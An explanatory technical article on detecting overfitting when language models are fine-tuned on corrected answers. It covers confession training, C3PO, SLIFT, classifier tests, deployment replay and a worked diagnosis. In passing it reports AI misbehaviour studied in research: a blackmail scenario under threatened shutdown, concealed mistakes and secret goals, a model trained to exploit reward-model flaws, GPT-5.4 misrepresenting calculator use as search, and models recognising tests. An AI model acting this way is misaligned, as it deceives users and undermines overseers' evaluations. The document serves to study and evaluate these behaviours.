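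Training on the model's own mistakes preserved its accuracy. On questions the original model could answer, the version trained this way was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 48% for the version trained on outside mistakes. The original model was wrong 9% of the time when retested, although the summary of the work gives its rate as essentially zero.

But honesty transferred much less well after training on the model's own mistakes than after training on outside mistakes. In one test, the model had to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, and the user then asked whether the answer was true. After training on outside mistakes, the model's confession rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than with no training. Training on outside mistakes also made the model admit secret goals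 far more often.

A plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the outside mistakes are answers the model never gave before. To fit them, it must learn to give such answers about half the time, which is close to the error rate of 48%. By contrast, a model that already answers a question correctly about half the time needs to change little to fit data in which half the answers are wrong.

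The difference in honesty is harder to explain. Chaurasia and colleagues suspected that the model believed its own mistakes, so learning to confess them did not teach it to admit errors elsewhere. They compared mistakes the model gave 13% of the time on average with mistakes it gave 65% of the time, and found almost no difference in transfer. They also checked whether the model had merely learned to reject its own answers. It rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other version did (47% against 27%), but both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere.

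All of these results come from GPT-4.1, and most come from a single training run per version, so they need repeating. The two teams also use "on-policy" differently. Li, Phuong and Tan call their original method on-policy because training makes the model produce the errors itself, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the same method off-policy because the errors came from outside the model.

### Corrections applied where they do not belong

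A correction can also change behaviour in cases it wasn't meant for. Someone who tells an assistant not to use emojis in emails to their boss probably still wants them in messages to friends. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme risk, that a model fine-tuned to estimate carbohydrates in meals will try to do so when the request has nothing to do with food.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed an early remedy called C3PO. It starts from one sentence of feedback, such as an instruction to answer Python coding questions with code alone, and builds three sets of prompts:

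- Prompts where the feedback applies, such as a request to write a queue in Python.
- Similar prompts where it does not, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- Unrelated prompts, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

For the first set, the model answers and then revises its answer to follow the feedback, which makes a correction pair. For the other two, the training data contains the model's original answers, unchanged. The loss combines preference training on the corrections with imitation of the unchanged answers:

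Loss = DPO(corrections) + λ₁ × SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ × SFT(similar)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the unchanged examples count. Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback. The first column below shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (1 is best), and the second shows how much its behaviour changed elsewhere (0 is best).

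| Method | Improvement where wanted | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFT with unchanged examples | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on corrections | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Adding unchanged examples to SFT made the model more selective but less responsive to the feedback, while adding them to DPO improved both scores. DPO alone may have changed the model so much that it did worse even on the prompts it was meant to improve, though the experiment doesn't establish this. A stricter version of C3PO, designed to preserve the model's whole probability distribution on prompts where the feedback didn't apply, made the model follow the feedback less where it did apply.

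The paper also derives what DPO would learn from perfect training on such corrections. Let π₋ be the model's distribution over answers before revision and π₊ its distribution after revision. With the original model as the reference, the ideal result is:

π(answer) ∝ [π₊(answer) / π₋(answer)^(1−β)]^(1/β)

When β is 1, this is π₊, so the model learns to answer directly as it would after revising. A smaller β exaggerates the change. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and revision makes the odds 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, the odds become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the favoured answer has a probability of 98%. The formula covers only prompts where the feedback applies, and the corrections for those prompts don't show the model where the new behaviour should stop.

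Gentler training does not necessarily keep a learned behaviour from spreading to other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when researchers fine-tuned whole models, the more strongly a model learned a behaviour in one subject, the more the behaviour spread to others. Changing the training settings or adding regularization, which penalizes large changes, generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned. Updating only the last three layers of the network sometimes let the two change separately.

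A more recent method, SLIFT, determines how widely each correction should apply before training on it (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Different Feedback, Different Updates*). It splits each user's feedback into separate points and compares them with the original request. A point counts as a fix if every good answer to the request would have to satisfy it, such as the correction of a factual error. It counts as a refinement if it suits only some good answers, such as a wish for an analogy from cooking. SLIFT ignores anything else, including new requests.

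When the researchers used Ministral3-14B to sort points from real conversations, only 18% were fixes, while 44% were refinements and 38% gave no reliable direction. By this count, a developer who treated every complaint as a correction to the model's default behaviour would be wrong most of the time, although Ministral3-14B may have sorted some points incorrectly.

SLIFT trains the default behaviour only on fixes, by applying self-distillation to the original answer. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given the fix. SLIFT doesn't write a corrected answer, because a rewrite often changes more than the user complained about. A second component then checks whether the finished answer needs a refinement. Its training includes many examples of answers that should be left unchanged.

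The full system scored 69.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Without the examples of leaving answers alone, it scored 57.6%, below the untrained model's 65.9%, probably because it kept refining answers that already met the instructions.

### Unfamiliar prompts and familiar answers

In earlier experiments, training mostly worked better when the answers were close to what the model would write, but Claude improved most when the training conversations were unlike its test. Both findings can hold because a developer can choose the prompts and the answers separately. Claude wrote and rewrote the advice itself, so the conversations could differ greatly from the test while the answers stayed close to what it would write.

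Training on prompts unlike the test helps because the model can't learn to pass by recognising the test's details. A model trained on copies of the blackmail test can learn to recognise the scene, with its revealing emails and looming shutdown, and behave well whenever it appears. The advice conversations lack those details, but they also involve a reasonable goal that someone could reach by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. An improvement on the test therefore probably comes from learning how to handle that conflict. Unfamiliar prompts without the conflict, such as conversations about gardening, would presumably have taught Claude nothing about blackmail.

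Dubiński and colleagues varied the answers while keeping the prompts fixed. They collected deliberately wrong answers from five models to 5,062 trivia questions. For each question, they ranked the answers by negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the model they were about to train, then used the rankings to make five datasets, from the most likely answers to the least likely. They included an instruction in every training prompt to answer trivia wrongly, as a game, and everything else normally.

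They then asked non-trivia questions with the same instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most likely wrong answers, 8.7% with the fourth dataset and 7.4% with the fifth. Qwen3-32B rose from 2.7% with the first dataset to 15.8% with the fourth. The less likely answers also came from different models, so likelihood may not be the only cause. The rates did not rise this way when the training prompts left out the instruction.

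In the self-report experiment, the mistakes from outside the model that damaged accuracy also made honesty transfer further. Li, Phuong and Tan suggest that learning to give false answers makes a model less truthful about them, so the confession training has more to change. If so, the same large update spread both the honesty and the errors. Some difference from what the trained model would write seems necessary in Claude's case too, since Claude's rewritten answers helped and its first drafts barely did. Kutasov and colleagues did not report how likely those rewrites were under the model they trained, so we don't know how much difference was needed.

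## How practitioners check for overfitting

Before training on corrected answers, a developer can measure how far they are from the model's own writing. This takes one pass of the model over the text, which uses far less compute than a training run.

### Likelihood at the edit sites

Practitioners compare the original and corrected answers token by token to find the edits, then compute the NLL of each edited token under the policy before it trains on them. They use the policy's own good answers as a baseline. If 30% of the edited tokens have a probability below 0.01, compared with 1% of the tokens in those answers, many of the edits use words that the policy almost never writes at that point. Part of this gap may be harmless, because models often make mistakes where their predictions are uncertain, and any correction there would be hard to predict. A fairer baseline is the NLL at the point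 where one of the policy's right answers diverges from one of its wrong answers to the same prompt.

*MInTRL* (2026) describes a method for inserting corrected steps into reinforcement learning and reports that the policy may give the inserted tokens extremely small probabilities. The training objective compares each token with the policy's earlier probability for it, so the method replaces that probability with a fixed value at the inserted tokens only.

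The log-likelihood of a whole answer can mislead because it depends on the answer's length. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) had a strong model correct Qwen3-8B's failed answers to school mathematics problems, with edits of different sizes. They subtracted the original answer's log-likelihood under Qwen from the corrected answer's. The median difference was −86 for the smallest edits and −433 for the largest rewrites. For the dataset's reference solutions it was +3,969, mainly because they were much shorter. Despite their higher likelihood, training on the reference solutions damaged Qwen's existing ability more than training on any of the edits.

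Even a per-token calculation can miss problems, because it gives the model the corrected text so far and tests only its prediction of the next token. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports on attempts to improve a small vision-language model by editing its weights directly. One edit for reading Arabic handwriting looked helpful under this kind of check but lowered the score by 0.012 when the model wrote its own answers. Testing edits on the edited model's own outputs partly solved the problem.

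### Counting lengths and phrases

Developers can compare the length of corrected answers with that of the originals, because preference training can exploit the difference. They can also compare it with the length of the policy's own good answers, because imitation can teach the policy that difference. To check wording, they can count how many corrected answers and how many originals contain each word or short phrase. A phrase that appears in 40% of corrected answers and 5% of originals is a warning if it has nothing to do with the repairs.

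These counts also help practitioners interpret later results. In one case in *Edits Without Abilities*, an apparent gain in mathematics came from a score that rewarded longer replies. But counting only finds features that someone has thought to count, and it is poor at finding differences in tone or structure.

### Can a classifier tell the answers apart?

A classifier can look for differences that nobody has listed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to work by Friedman in 2003 and set out the procedure:

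1. Take equal numbers of examples from two sources and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to guess the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test examples.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do as well.

If two sources of answers are the same, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have an accuracy near 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n test examples. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, its accuracy must exceed 52.6% with 1,000 test answers, or 58.2% with 100. Small tests can therefore miss real differences. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would detect the difference 94% of the time with 1,000 test answers, but only 26% of the time with 100. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes a related weakness, which is that examples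 used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test.

For correction data, the classifier is trained to distinguish corrected answers from good answers that the policy generated without help. Both sets should answer the same prompts, or the classifier may detect only that the corrected answers are about harder subjects. If its accuracy is high, the next step is to check which words or examples it classified most confidently. The policy may learn any stock phrases that turn up there, whereas facts that the policy used to get wrong are the intended corrections.

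Preference training needs a different version of the test, in which the classifier sees one answer from a held-out pair, without the prompt or the other answer, and guesses whether it is the corrected one. Nobody can tell whether "3 out of the 5 restaurants" is right without seeing the table in the prompt. If the classifier can still pick out the corrected answers, they probably differ from the uncorrected ones in something besides correctness.

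This test comes from natural language inference, where researchers call the second sentence of each pair the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that revealed the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) repeated the test on ten datasets and recommended reporting its result for every new dataset. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that on SNLI, a large dataset with three labels, a small model was right 88.3% of the time with both sentences and 69.4% with the hypothesis alone. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. According to *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural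 Language Inference* (2026), the words that revealed contradictions were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

The single-answer test works better with a simple word-counting classifier than with a large language model, which might detect false statements using facts learned in training. Natural preference pairs are a useful comparison because their good and bad answers also differ in style. The test can't detect a difference that appears only when the two answers are compared. For example, every corrected answer might be 20 words longer than its original, while lengths vary by hundreds of words between prompts.

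### What to plot during training

To catch likelihood displacement, developers need to plot the average log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Razin and colleagues' CHES score can flag pairs likely to cause it before training. Healthy-looking curves are weak evidence that training helped, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got very similar curves from a run that improved the model and one that made it worse.

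It also helps to plot the edit sites separately and list which tokens gain probability there. In five of the six tasks in *Edits Without Abilities*, removing a bad token promoted the next wrong one. In one of these tasks, pushing down about 70 formatting tokens raised the logit of the space character by 17. A plot of the rejected tokens would have shown only that their probability fell, as intended.

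Practitioners can test a model on corrections held out of training to see whether it is learning more than the training examples. In the Intervention Training experiments, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the corrected steps more likely on both training problems and unseen test problems. A rise on the training problems alone would suggest memorization. If the same editor made all the corrections, though, even a rise on both is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the editor's phrasing.

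The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) explains that this loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of the answers a model generates, and that those answers can get worse while the loss falls. Practitioners therefore have to sample answers at several points in training and judge them.

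Entropy and KL divergence show how much the model has changed. Both are most informative on natural prompts, where the developer wants little change. Rising entropy can mean that the model has half-learned the corrections, and a later fall can mean that it has memorised them. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated system that diagnoses training faults, changes the settings and reruns training to see whether signals such as reward, KL, entropy and response length recover. Such signals are better at detecting unstable training than unwanted habits, since a model can pick up an editor's habit while training stays stable.

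An average KL divergence can hide a large change at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, on competition mathematics. Next-token predictions hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one model and more than 98% in the other. Developers should therefore check the positions where predictions changed most as well as the average.

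*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to edit weights so that models stop reciting memorised text. Besides measuring KL on random contexts, it tests other contexts where the suppressed tokens are the right ones. This second test would suit corrections well. For the restaurant correction, it would mean checking that the model still writes "only 2" when there are two restaurants.

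### Synthetic pairs beside natural pairs

The most direct way to spot overfitting during preference training is to plot two accuracies together. The first is the share of held-out correction pairs on which the policy favours the corrected answer. The second is the share of natural pairs, where the policy wrote both answers, on which it favours the better one. Both are measured by DPO's margin, which is zero for every pair before training, so the curves start with the first updates.

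Natural pairs are often harder, so lower accuracy on them is weak evidence of overfitting. A widening gap between accuracy on corrected pairs and on natural pairs suggests overfitting more strongly, especially if accuracy on the natural pairs falls. With 400 natural pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. The comparison also tests only how the model ranks existing answers, and a model that ranks them well may still write poor ones.

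*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the reward DPO implicitly assigns to an answer tracks the answer's length as well as its quality. For each chosen answer, it takes this reward, the log of π/π_ref, and correlates it with the answer's length and with a quality score from GPT-4. When TinyLlama, a small open model, was trained on all of UltraFeedback, the implicit reward correlated with both quality and length. Training only on pairs with a large gap in implicit reward between the two answers gave the weakest correlation with length and kept the correlation with quality. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores did not remove the length bias. GPT-4's scores may themselves favour long answers, so human ratings would be a better measure of quality.

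### New errors and sound answers

A random sample of held-out correction pairs is too easy a test because it contains the same kinds of error as the training data. Leaving whole kinds of error out of training makes a better test. In an experiment on hidden objectives, Anthropic trained a model to exploit 47 known flaws in reward models, then tested it on five held-out flaws and on new ones introduced during testing, to see whether it had learned a general aim or a list of tricks. The same question applies to a model trained on corrections.

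Developers should also test a model trained to repair answers on new mistakes it makes, not just on a fixed collection. They should sort these mistakes by type to see whether any type has become more common since training.

Practitioners can find another kind of damage by checking answers that needed no correction. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models to correct machine translations. On a literary dataset with inconsistent human corrections, all three model families made the translations worse on average. The models mostly copied the translation, and their edits rarely matched the human correction. On other datasets, their edits helped overall. An average score can therefore combine the effects of too little editing and bad editing, so it helps to report separately how often a model changes good answers and how often it fixes faulty ones.

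Practitioners can check a chatbot for overfitting by measuring both the fault that training was meant to correct and the opposite fault. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model flatters users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did but gives discouraging or moralising replies slightly more often, which a test of flattery alone would not have shown.

### Replaying real conversations

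A test of ordinary use needs a representative sample of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI gets one from recent ChatGPT conversations. The team takes conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how the model will behave after release. The team then checks the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the released model.

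The study compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test made up of user prompts that had led models to misbehave. Correction data often comes from prompts selected in much the same way. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7, which is about chance. In this small set of cases, a model's progress on prompts selected for failure was therefore a poor guide to its progress in ordinary use.

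OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like its predecessor worked about as well as replay, mainly because many rates had hardly changed.

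Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. The model and prompts were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay system, and most of the largest errors did. A developer testing corrections can do the same by replaying the model before training it on them. If the replayed replies look different from the model's real ones, the developer needs to fix the test before attributing differences to the training.

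Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. For coding agents, another model had to simulate the tools, and the team ran a version of the classifier test in which a model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The model did so 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the team gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other aids.

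The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it depends on the graders. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a check on production-like conversations that showed GPT-5.5 giving more overconfident answers. OpenAI suspected that the graders had raised false alarms. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to assume the worst until it has investigated a flaw in its test.

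Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI also tested replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### General ability

One benchmark is not enough to test for damage to other abilities. Deshmukh and colleagues used three methods to train Qwen3-8B on corrections to mathematics problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. Their own method makes minimal corrections and updates them as the model changes. SPOT uses a fixed set of minimal corrections, and SODA combines SFT on corrections with a preference stage. The table shows the change in percentage points on MATH-500, MMLU and a programming test. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Qwen solved 71% of them before training.

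| Method | MATH-500 | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed corrections | +4.1 | +6.3 | −3.5 |
| SPOT | −19.5 | +4.7 | −0.8 |
| SODA | −11.9 | +6.4 | −2.4 |

All three models improved on MMLU, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have approved every run. But SPOT and SODA hurt performance on mathematics of ordinary difficulty, the same subject as the corrections. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may differ if the runs are repeated.

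The last check is a test that looks unlike the training prompts, such as the separate audits on which Claude failed to improve. A model may recognise that it is being tested here too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Control runs

The checks so far can show that something went wrong but not why, because corrected data differs from natural data in several ways. To find the cause, a developer repeats the training with one change, keeping the prompts, number of updates and other settings the same where possible.

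One control run keeps the prompts but replaces each correction with the best of several answers from the model. If the harm disappears, the prompts alone did not cause it. The control fails when the model has too few good answers, because a model that learns almost nothing will also seem unharmed. In one comparison by Deshmukh and colleagues, the model was right in only about 6% of its attempts, and training on those successes produced 16% of the full method's improvement on the training problems. The developer therefore has to check that the model learned something.

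The same team compared corrected answers from different sources, using school mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B always failed. The last column gives the model's score on other problems from the same benchmark.

| Source of corrected answers | Training problems solved | Other problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 95.5% |
| Strong model, minimal edits | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen's own edits, given the answer | 21.9% | 92.4% |
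| Reference solutions | 48.9% | 74.4% |

Training on the reference solutions taught the model nearly as much as training on the strong model's edits but did far more damage elsewhere. Editors can also differ in which answers they fix. A 32-billion-parameter editor corrected only 9.2% of the failures on its first try, so a fair comparison should use only prompts that both editors corrected. Two language models may also share habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that a classifier trained to spot giveaway patterns in one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. If both editors cause the same harm, testing a human editor as well is useful.

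**Larger edits by the same editor.** Deshmukh and colleagues also asked the strong model for more extensive rewrites, all of them correct. With the largest, the model solved less than half as many training problems as with minimal edits, and its score on other problems fell from 91.6% to 80.7%. Since correctness was the same, the extra rewriting must have caused the difference. Their theory predicts this too. It bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one, and the bound includes the term

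η × m × H

where m is the average number of tokens an edit changes, H is the maximum answer length, and η limits how much one changed token can affect a later choice. More rounds of training do not shrink this term, but smaller edits do.

A fixed set of corrections can be safe for a short run but harmful in a long one, so practitioners check whether training for fewer epochs gives better results. This takes little extra work if they have saved checkpoints. In the same study, models trained on a fixed set scored slightly above their starting level on other problems for the first 25 updates, but dropped to 76% of that level by update 50 and eventually to 60%. When the team renewed the corrections from the current model's errors, the score held steady throughout.

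A developer can check for overfitting by training with a smaller share of corrections, for example by replacing three quarters of them with ordinary good answers while keeping the number of updates the same. Deleting them without replacement would also shorten training or repeat the remaining examples more often. If the harm shrinks in proportion to their share, the corrections are probably responsible, but the developer still won't know what is wrong with them.

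Practitioners need to repeat every run with different random seeds. In Deshmukh and colleagues' comparison of training objectives, the results of SFT on corrected answers varied at least three times as much between seeds as the results of the preference methods.

### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers questions about accounting software and sometimes describes menu options that don't exist. The developer collects 4,000 of these answers, has a stronger model correct them, and runs DPO for three epochs. The developer tests the result on 500 held-out correction pairs, 500 natural pairs ranked by support staff, and 1,000 replayed customer questions.

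| | Accuracy, correction pairs | Accuracy, natural pairs | Questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 78% |
| Epoch 1 | 83% | 62% | 77% |
| Epoch 2 | 91% | 59% | 75% |
| Epoch 3 | 95% | 54% | 71% |

Accuracy on correction pairs rises while the other two measures fall. In the single-answer test, a word-counting classifier picks out the corrected answer 89% of the time, relying mostly on the words "contact" and "support". The editor had ended most corrections by advising the customer to contact support. When the developer deletes that advice from the held-out corrected answers, the trained model's accuracy on them drops from 95% to 68%, so much of its apparent success came from recognising that one sentence.

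The advice may still not be what harmed the answers to customers. The prompts were all difficult, the corrected menu names may have been very unlikely under the model, and three epochs may have been too many. The developer therefore trains again on the 2,500 prompts for which the untrained model gave at least one good answer in 16 tries. These are the results on the replayed questions:

| Training | Invented menu options | Fully answered | Advises contacting support |
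|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 78% | 9% |
| Corrections, three epochs | 6% | 72% | 44% |
| Corrections, one epoch | 9% | 77% | 21% |
| One quarter corrections | 9% | 77% | 19% |
| Model's own best answers | 10% | 79% | 9% |
| Second editor's corrections | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| First editor's, advice deleted | 6% | 82% | 10% |

With 1,000 questions, differences of less than about four points could be due to chance. Training on the model's own best answers to the same prompts for three epochs did no harm, so neither the prompts nor the length of training is enough to explain the drop. Training for one epoch or on a quarter of the corrections reduced both the harm and the benefit, which would happen with almost any fault in the corrections. Training on the second editor's corrections, which repaired the same menu names, did not cause the drop, so the names were not the problem either.

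The two editors probably differ in more than one habit, so the last run changes only the closing advice. The share of fully answered questions rises from 72% to 82%. If both editors' corrections had done harm, the developer would have looked next at the NLL of the menu names and at habits the editors share. If the model's own best answers had done harm too, the developer would mainly have suspected the prompts or the training settings.

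The developer has already used these 1,000 customer questions to choose among several runs, so they should test the final model on new ones before releasing it. Some of the new questions should be ones that only the support team can resolve, because a model trained on answers without the advice to contact support may no longer give it when a customer needs it.
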